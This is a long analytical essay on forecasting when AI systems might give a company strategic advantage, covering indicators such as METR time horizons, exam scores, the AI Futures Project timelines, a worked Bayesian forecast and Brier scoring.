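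Prediction fits the explanation less well, because feedback is slow and nobody gets a second try. Developers can partly make up for this by having bots practise on thousands of past questions. A forecast is also a much shorter project than an attack or a year of trading. The bot does some research and gives one number, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. Matching professional forecasters is impressive, but it is weaker evidence that skills have combined than success in those longer projects would be.

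The gap in dates makes the comparison less fair to business. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, so models from the time of Project Vend were bad at hacking too. Companies have also trained their models very heavily on code, which helps with hacking more than with shopkeeping. A forecaster can say that whole cyberattacks have come within AI's reach, but comparing a shop from 2025 with a hacking test from November 2026 is a poor way to measure how far business lags.

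### How fast the opponent can respond

Success against passive opponents is a poor predictor of success against opponents who can study the AI or adapt during the contest. The newsroom's vending machine and the Go programs that lost to otherwise terrible players are both examples. But the rise in real cyberattacks suggests that tests against passive opponents do predict what happens to people who don't respond.

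It therefore helps to ask whether the opponent can react before the AI has won. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours. Against such an attack, a security team that needs four days to investigate an alert is little better than no team, while one that responds in ten minutes could interrupt the attack dozens of times. A shop's customers respond within minutes to a price that is too low, and traders respond within seconds. A large company may need years to change its products in response to a new competitor, so an AI-run rival could do well against it with a plan that assumes it won't react.

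Better evidence on cyberattack should come soon. AISI has said it will build networks with active monitoring and people or systems that respond in real time. One success on such a network should change a forecast more than another perfect score on an unguarded one.

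## Choose the indicators to track

An indicator is a regularly measurable quantity whose change should move the forecast. Most of the numbers that AI companies advertise are poor indicators. For each kind of contest, a forecaster should decide in advance which results matter most. In cyber operations, for example, a win against active defenders should count for more than another perfect score on an unguarded network.

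### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator measures the bottleneck. If clinical trials are the bottleneck for a drug company's AI, the indicator to track is the length of a trial, because a better score in chemistry shouldn't change when the company starts to beat its competitors.

Somebody also has to publish each indicator's value repeatedly. Epoch AI's test of whether agents can match SDPO, a recent training technique developed by humans, is some of the best evidence of how well AI can do AI research, but a single result can't show a trend. Developers also shouldn't be able to raise the value just by training for it. That is easy with a public set of questions and much harder with tasks the organisers keep secret.

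An indicator should change before the outcome it is meant to forecast. An AI company's revenue from medicines would settle whether it can beat other firms at their own business, but that revenue is reported too late to help with a forecast. An earlier indicator is whether the company lets its AI design trials without consulting anyone, which might happen years before the revenue arrives.

The forecaster also needs to write down a threshold before seeing the result, and the threshold should include a success rate. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both claims can be true, because saying that a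 system "can" do a task doesn't specify how often it succeeds.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used a clearer threshold. Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might bring a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 managed 2 hours 17 minutes, which Greenblatt took as evidence against very fast progress. At that year's pace of one doubling every 135 days, closing the gap would take about eight months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours only six months after GPT-5. It is better to estimate the delay that a missed threshold implies than to treat the miss as refuting the forecast.

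### Why exam scores are weak indicators

Exam scores are easy to understand and are published for almost every new model, but they stop rising long before AI stops improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores on MMLU, a test of subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has memorized the answers. Between 2023 and 2025, the MMLU score rose by only about four points, while METR's 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to over 2 hours for GPT-5.

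The usual remedy is a harder exam. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. The best score was 44.7% by April 2026, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools, so this exam will soon stop being informative too.

A steady gain in ability produces uneven gains in exam scores. On a logistic curve like Epoch AI's, an improvement that lifts a score from 50% to 73% would lift a score of 95% only to 98%. A more serious problem is that exam questions are fully specified and have one right answer. AI is already strongest under those conditions, so exams won't reveal the weakest skills, which a forecaster needs to know about.

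### Eight indicators

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a forecaster interested in a different contest should choose others.

| Indicator | Definition | Publisher | Latest value | Change that should move a forecast | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest necessary skill | Success rate on the step the system does worst | OpenAI, for AI research | 25% on complex inference coding | Above 50% on similar tasks | The real weak point may have no test |
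| Success on every try | Share of tasks the system gets right on all attempts and variants | Google, once | 85.8% on easy questions, average of the five best models | Above 95% on new questions | Easy questions aren't steps in a project |
| 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | How much task length a system loses when it has to be more reliable | METR | About 0.17 to 0.25, but about 0.08 in OpenAI's own work | Above 0.3 in real work | The fitted curve partly decides the answer |
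| Spread of horizons | Longest horizon divided by the shortest across domains | METR, in 2025 | Software 40 to 100 times computer use | Below 10 | Companies can train for the benchmarks |
| Delay before judgement catches up | Time between expert level on a checkable task and on a version that needs judgement | Nobody | Unknown | Under a year on two different tasks | Judges may change their standards |
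| Unaided completion | Share of whole projects finished without human help | AISI, Epoch AI, CRUX | 12 of 12 attacks on one unguarded network; 0 of 2 research papers accepted | A win over active defenders, or half of papers accepted | One target, or an opponent that doesn't react |
| Sign of the team gain | Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two | Academic researchers, irregularly | Negative on average in experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Zero or below in two trials with well-trained people | Badly organised teams make people look useless |
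| Benchmark horizon divided by real-work horizon | How far tests overstate the length of real task AI can do | Naam, from company data | 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, at 80% success | Below 10 | People time the tasks differently and give better agents harder work |

To measure the delay before judgement catches up, someone would need pairs of tasks. In the first task of a pair, an AI might make a program run faster, which can be checked by timing the program. In the second, it might decide which of ten such changes are worth keeping in a product that people will maintain for years, which experienced engineers would have to assess.

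METR's test of how well models design AI evaluations is the closest indicator so far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that a year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", though METR's staff still wouldn't use any of the designs. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't say how fast models are improving at them.

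A shrinking spread of horizons might not mean that AI is becoming more general. A critic of METR argues in Transformer, an AI publication, that many of the task lengths in other domains are guesses, and that companies train their models aggressively for all of these benchmarks. At least one of the domains should therefore be one that developers have little reason to train for.

A forecaster with time for only two indicators should probably track the weakest necessary skill and whether the system can finish whole projects without help. If the weakest skill improves a lot and the system still can't finish them, the list of necessary skills is probably missing one.

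### How to read the time horizon

METR's original method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen dropped this assumption in their October reanalysis. Their simpler model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the AI's ability, and β is how steeply success falls with difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can bend but never go down, and it is the same for every AI. This model predicted results they had held back better than a straight line did, on all 12 of their measures.

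The curve f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 means much less than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two rises look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. A forecaster shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small changes of pace in 2023 and 2024.

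The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how f behaves beyond that. Horizons could jump from a week to several months with little real improvement if f flattens again, or stall while AI keeps getting better if it steepens.

Fithian and Nguyen also plotted the ability score α without converting it into hours. The rescaled score matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may really show general software skill, with hours as a rough label.

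This fits ErnestScribbler's November robustness check, in which the doubling time held steady even though the hours could be off by a factor of 2.3. METR counts only the people who finished a task, so tasks that many people failed look shorter than they should. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error of 2.3 times is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current 3.6 months per doubling it would move the date of a threshold by only a little over four months. The growth rate could also be biased. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of the recent models that can solve them would be underestimated. Real growth would then be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

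The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in November's new set are also estimates. Lee points out that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone suitable who was willing to do it.

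With so few long tasks, a single result can be very noisy. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at today's pace. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

A METR employee's forecast shows how strongly one such result can sway even an expert. The employee's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After the Opus 4.6 estimate came out in February, the employee concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer plausible for AI to be failing half of its 24-hour tasks by December. The employee was right, since the best public models had passed 24 hours on METR's new tasks by November. But the original forecast had already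 given that outcome an even chance, and results from a second model or a second set of tasks would have been a safer reason to rule out a horizon below 24 hours.

Even good data wouldn't settle what happens next. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to METR's results. The models fit the existing data about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

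Measured progress also depends on the choice of yardstick. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI's horizon as the task length up to which it is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by the usual measure over the same period. The gap arises partly because AI and human reliability both fall as tasks get longer. When the two lines are nearly parallel, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. The faster rate shows that AI could overtake people on long tasks suddenly, but it shouldn't replace the usual doubling time in a forecast of what AI can do.

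### What the 80% horizon adds

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so on the curve

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 4^(−1/β)

where β is the slope, this time using natural logarithms of task length. For GPT-5, whose horizons were 25 and 137 minutes according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the ratio is 0.18. That is just another way of stating the slope.

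METR (2026) warned in a January note that getting better at long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose a model's 50% horizon doubles from 2 hours to 4 because it starts solving some very long tasks, and its success curve flattens from a slope of 1 to 0.6. Its 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to 24, although it hasn't become worse at anything.

Fithian and Nguyen also found that, on all but one of their measures, giving every AI the same slope predicted results better than giving each its own. With a shared slope, every AI has the same ratio. Most of the differences between models' published ratios may therefore be noise, so a forecaster shouldn't react to small ones.

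It is better to run each task several times and count how often the AI succeeds. All of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures are therefore on tasks the AI can't do. But according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once and only four reliably, so greater consistency could still improve results on long tasks a lot.

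Repeated runs can also show when failures happen. An AI might be equally likely to fail at any moment of a task, or it might often misunderstand the task at the start but rarely fail later. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the usual curve can't distinguish these patterns but repeated runs can. The difference matters because a person could catch an early misunderstanding with one quick check, whereas errors spread over the whole task need constant supervision.

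### Measures of automation inside AI companies

Time horizons measure what AI can do in a test, but a company may use it for much more or much less. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their research and whether people can still oversee it. Some of them would be very useful for forecasting advantage:

- **Permission lists** record what an AI may do with different levels of human approval, including none. A company has little reason to let an unreliable AI start an expensive training run, so a longer list would be good evidence of trust. But competition could also push a company to grant permissions too early.
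- **Researchers' time** shows where people are still needed. If the share spent on checking AI's work rises from 10% to 40%, checking is probably the new bottleneck. Tracking software could measure this, though staff might object to it.
- **AI's role in major decisions**, such as which research to pursue, would come from staff surveys. It is one of the few measures aimed directly at judgement.
- **Defects in AI's work** would come from going back over finished code and experiments. Chan and colleagues would worry if defects and AI's role in major decisions rose together. If defects fell as AI took on more decisions, that would be strong evidence that its judgement had improved.
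- **The capital share** is spending on computing as a percentage of all research spending.

The capital share is easy to calculate, but it can mislead because it also depends on pay. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If rivals bid up researchers' pay and the staff bill doubles, the share falls to 67%, even if AI is doing more of the work. Separating the computing that agents use from the computing that trains models would make the measure clearer. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, each would spend almost $6 million over 250 working days.

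Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing people, AI and human-AI teams on the same research tasks, which would show whether the team gain is positive or negative. They warn that the result depends on how skilled the people are. If one year's trial uses graduate students and the next uses senior researchers, the team gain could rise even though the AI has improved.

OpenAI now publishes figures close to several of these, including agent use compared with labour costs, how researchers spend their time, and the number of experiments they run. But it cautions that its overall progress will probably grow more slowly than these figures. Twice as many experiments won't produce twice as many discoveries if researchers were already running the most promising ones.

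### What companies don't disclose

Most of these measures depend on data that only the companies have. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions against it.

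Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants AI companies to compete to be the most open. But Anthropic's worry that the details would help other developers is reasonable. Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would help with forecasting AI progress in general, but would be much less useful for forecasting strategic advantage because they don't show which company is ahead.

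Unreleased models are the largest gap in the public indicators. METR's chart covers only public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and horizons double every 3.6 months, its internal horizon could be about twice the best public one. Its rivals might feel the effects before any public indicator changed.

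Forecasters can't assume that an unpublished figure is high, because companies may withhold weak results as well as strong ones. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share good results for marketing and perhaps leave out bad ones, whereas Anthropic withheld evidence partly because it might be valuable. If OpenAI stopped publishing how often its agents succeed at real work, it would be sensible to widen the forecast in both directions and stop treating the last published figure as current.

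## Calculate the forecast and keep score

The question about an AI company's other businesses is the best of the three examples for a worked forecast. It asks whether such a company will take in at least $5 billion in each of two industries outside AI, software and advertising during a financial year ending by 31 December 2030. This question uses every step of the method because the company may hire people, whereas the surprise tournament forbids human help.

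Suppose the two industries are insurance and online retail. All the dates and probabilities in the worked forecast are invented. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the forecast.

### Give each skill a date

It helps to work backwards from the deadline. The company would need about two years to get licences, find customers and complete a year of sales at that size, so it must have the necessary skills by the end of 2028, about two years from now.

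A forecaster rarely knows enough about a skill to draw a detailed curve of possible arrival dates, so a simple formula will do:

chance that the skill has arrived after t years = t² / (t² + m²)

Here m is the median, the time by which the skill has a 50% chance of having arrived. That chance is 20% at half the median and 80% at twice the median. The remaining 20% is spread over a long tail of later times, which seems right for skills like driving that took far longer than people expected.

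The medians depend on what sort of world we are in. In a fast world, AI's weak skills improve quickly, perhaps because AI companies automate their research. In a slow world, developers have to fix each weakness separately. Each world gets a 50% chance in this forecast.

| Skill | Median, fast world | Median, slow world | Chance by end of 2028, fast | Chance by end of 2028, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
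| Predicting claims and demand better than established firms | 6 months | 1 year | 94% | 80% |
| Running a business for months without losing track of it | 1 year | 3 years | 80% | 31% |
| Resisting customers and suppliers who try to cheat it | 1 year | 4 years | 80% | 20% |
| Judging what to sell and when to stop | 2 years | 6 years | 50% | 10% |
| Winning over regulators and partners | 2 years | 4 years | 50% | 20% |
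| **All five** | | | **15%** | **0.1%** |

The last row is the product of the five chances in each column, which assumes that the skills arrive independently within each world. Averaging the two products gives 7.6%.

### Why correlation matters so much

A forecaster could easily make the mistake of averaging the two worlds before multiplying. The five skills then have chances of 87%, 55%, 50%, 30% and 35%, which multiply to only 2.5%, a third of the earlier forecast. The chance for each skill hasn't changed, but the calculation now leaves out the skills' tendency to arrive together.

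The effect is even larger in a simpler example with five skills that each have a 50% chance of arriving within two years. The chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if they are independent, and 50% if one cause controls them all.

For a case in between, suppose two influences of equal size determine when each skill arrives: a push that all five share, such as how well automated research works, and a drag specific to that skill. The correlation between any two skills is then 0.5. All five arrive in time only if the shared push is bigger than all five drags. The chance of that is one in six, because the push must be the largest of six equally variable quantities.

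| Correlation between skills | All of five skills | All of ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

So two forecasters who agree about each skill can differ by a factor of 16 on the probability that AI has all five skills, and by a factor of about 500 with ten skills. Most arguments about AI timelines are about how fast a particular skill is improving, but it may be more productive to argue about whether a delay in one skill would make delays in the others more likely.

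We can't put the correlations between benchmark scores straight into this calculation, because they measure whether a model that beats another at mathematics also beats it at coding. We need to know how far bad luck with one skill predicts bad luck with another, and nobody has enough finished cases to measure that. We have to guess, and the two-world method at least makes the guess visible.

### Ways round, delays and rivals

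The company may not need the AI to have every skill. A skill may turn out to be unnecessary, a stronger skill may replace it, or people may supply it. If w is the chance that one of these works, the chance that the skill doesn't hold the company back rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − w)

| Skill | Possible way round | w | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting claims and demand | None, because this is the company's edge | 0% | 94% | 80% |
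| Running the business | Human managers supervise | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| Resisting cheats | Fixed limits on discounts and payments | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Judging what to sell | Experienced executives decide | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| Winning over regulators | Lawyers, and a partner with a licence | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| **All five** | | | **58%** | **18%** |

The average is now 38%, five times what it was. Most of the 18% in the slow world comes from people, so a forecast that leaves people out would be far too low for any contest that allows them.

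Having the skills isn't the same as having the sales, though. Three more things have to happen:

- The company tries to enter two outside industries, instead of selling its AI to the firms already there (50%).
- Both businesses grow to $5 billion a year in time (40%).
- Rivals, who can rent similar AI and hire similar people, don't take the customers first (50%).

Together these have a 10% chance, which brings the forecast to 3.8%.

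Even if we knew that all five skills would arrive in time, the forecast would only rise to 10%. A forecaster could therefore improve it more by checking whether AI companies are applying for insurance licences than by studying AI benchmarks. The length of the delay also matters a lot. If the company took three years instead of two, it would need the skills by the end of 2027, and the forecast would fall to 1.8%.

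These business figures are based on an AI helping a fairly ordinary company. Someone who expects superintelligence next year should change them too, since such a system might find customers much faster than any firm has.

### Update on one new reading

Suppose that during 2027 the UK AI Security Institute reports that a model has taken over a test network while a security team was defending it. This isn't one of the five skills, but it would be more likely in the fast world, say 60% against 20% in the slow one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

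new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading in the fast world / chance in the slow world)

The old odds were 1 to 1, so the new odds are 3 to 1. The fast world now has a 75% chance, and the forecast rises from 3.8% to 4.8%.

If the institute runs the test all year and no model wins, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 80%. The probability of the fast world falls to 33%, and the forecast falls to 3.2%.

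We can check these numbers by averaging the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their chances. Today's chance of a win is the average of 60% and 20%, which is 40%, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 4.8% + 0.6 × 3.2%, or 3.8%, the same as today's forecast. The two must always match, so a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise the forecast should raise it now.

### The AI Futures Project's dates for automated research

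The best-known published forecast of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, which released *AI 2027*. In its model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. In the third stage, the automated researchers speed up AI progress further.

The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To date it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used three separate trends: METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers. They gave most weight to uplift, and published a simple version:

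months to go = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would give, and d is how many months u − 1 takes to double. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months. Growing u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value for today's uplift, which moves the date to spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves it to November 2027.

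AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, then the member with the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

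METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes position") reports that the yearly rise in Anthropic's capability score had increased from about 15 points to about 29. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of this increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, since the yearly rise had grown by about 90%.

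They then used a computer to do the kind of calculation done by hand in the worked forecast. Their model produces many simulated futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027. Simple trend extrapolations mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, with the latest in mid-2028. All the members now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

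### What the sceptics say

Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November, so the filtered forecast rests on a few unusual simulations. A reading this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model or the reading is wrong.

As a rough example, suppose a forecaster gave the model an 80% chance of being about right, and thinks the reading had a 20% chance of occurring if the model is wrong. The odds on the model fall from 4 to 1 to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. Lifland and colleagues look for reasons why their model was wrong, but hadn't reached firm conclusions when they published.

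Another worry is the complexity of the group's model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) pointed out that it had 33 parameters, and that one of them, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The group later switched to uplift partly in response. METR's alternative has eight parameters and uses Amdahl's law, so the work left to people limits the speed of progress. It assumes that AI never does quite all of the work and never develops superhuman research taste, but it still predicts 99% automation in about 2032. The note suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down.

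*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the November update. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then became less comfortable with them. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power researchers use for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would surely give them more computers to work with.

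I would attribute some of this to AI, since AI may be why the company wants the computers. But it still weakens the forecast, because AI can't yet make more chips just by doing better research.

Tadepalli also doubts the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep today's AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies today's AI speeds up the researchers by a factor of only about 1.3, and overall progress by 1.1. The survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

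Two other objections matter more for strategic advantage. First, METR's evidence is about AI research, so it doesn't show whether an AI that masters that field will also master business or politics, where data are harder to collect. Davidson likewise updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion of progress afterwards. Second, Google's latest Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public tests, although Google seems to have automated less of its research than Anthropic has. If a company can catch up with less automation, a lead in automated research may not give much of an advantage yet.

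Given these objections, I wouldn't adopt the 2027 dates as a central forecast, but I wouldn't treat those dates as a remote possibility either. In the worked forecast, it seems reasonable to raise the probability of the fast world from 50% to 60% or 70%.

### How forecasters have done

Sarma and colleagues complain that too few long-range AI forecasts have come due for anyone to judge how reliable the methods are. There is a better record for forecasts of a year or two.

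In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| What they predicted | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained it |
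|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

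The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, but they expected only half the revenue that the companies achieved and about three times as much public concern as there was. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected such machines later. A good record of predicting next year's test scores is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for superintelligence.

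Forecasts made since then have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters on one panel expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd thought FrontierMath scores would be 32% by the end of 2026, but they were 94% by September. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, because what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

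This is biased, though, because in October 2026 a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, errs in the other direction by the project's own grading. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August the project put it at 70% to 90%.

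Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who came third in the AI Digest survey, gave a median forecast in January of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. That forecast is harder to grade than it looks. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher because progress seemed to have sped up. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* raised the guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

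Cotra's January forecast was off by less than a fifth of a doubling, and the March forecast by almost two doublings, when measured against the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. But METR had switched to a new and harder set of tasks, and the March forecast was about tasks like the old ones. The best models might well manage 100 hours on those, so either forecast, or in a sense both, may have been right.

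### Four common errors

Cotra's case shows how easily a threshold can move after the fact, even when everybody is honest, so a forecaster should decide beforehand what happens if the test changes. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also need a rule set in advance, because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, somebody will point to a law or a delayed training run and say that the condition failed. The milestone is also hard to check, because no company is likely to fire all its researchers to find out whether AI has reached it.

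Another error is to extrapolate from AI's strongest skill. In the worked forecast, the skill of predicting claims and demand has an 87% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If we assumed the other skills would arrive with it, the final forecast would be 8.7% instead of 3.8%. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding that AI progress has sped up.

The opposite error is to assume that AI will stay bad at whatever it does worst now. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because solving problems with known answers had seemed so different from having original ideas. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected this to happen in about 2054. Todd thinks AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date. The proof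 of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The last error, counting one cause twice, is the hardest to notice. Two independent readings that each favour the fast world by 3 to 1 raise its chance from 50% to 90%. If the second only repeats the first, the chance should rise only to 75%. Anyone who read METR's assessment in November, then several essays by people who had changed their minds because of it, had read one piece of evidence several times. Some of that evidence wasn't new, since Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

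The three methods of dating the automated coder aren't very independent, though Kokotajlo was similarly impressed in August that they gave nearly the same answer "independently". A better model raises the time horizon, the uplift and the revenue at once, and the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods. The agreement suggests that no single trend is misleading the forecasters, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that the trends share.

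### Score it

The Brier score for a set of yes-or-no forecasts is

(1/N) Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The main advantage of the Brier score, where lower is better, is that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive raises it to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

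We can try it on the AI Digest survey, which also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Three related decisions by one company are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting.

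This is a serious problem for forecasts of strategic advantage. If no AI company has its two $5 billion businesses by 2030, a forecast of 3.8% will score 0.001, but so will many careless ones. A forecast of 10% would score 0.01, which also looks excellent. Forecasters can learn something before 2030 only by scoring the parts. Each of the five skills can have its own test and deadline, and so can the company's decision to enter a new industry. A forecaster with twenty such questions, many of them with chances between 20% and 80%, should have a meaningful score by the end of 2028.

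### Decide in advance what would change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers. For example, people who expect AGI to be a long way off should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, so the second trigger could be met fairly soon.

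For the worked forecast, the list might look like this:

| What happens by 31 December 2027 | Input that changes | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats active defenders in the AI Security Institute's tests | Fast world, from 50% to 75% | 4.8% |
| The institute runs such tests all year and no model wins | Fast world, from 50% to 33% | 3.2% |
| An AI company starts selling in two outside industries | Chance that it tries, from 50% to 100% | 7.6% |
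| No AI company sells anything in an outside industry | Chance that it tries, from 50% to 15% | 1.1% |

The list should also include what wouldn't change the forecast. If the institute runs no such test, the probability of the fast world stays at 50%, and a new record on a mathematics exam doesn't change it either. Giving a dated copy to someone who disagrees with the forecast is worthwhile, because they will have a good reason to keep it.
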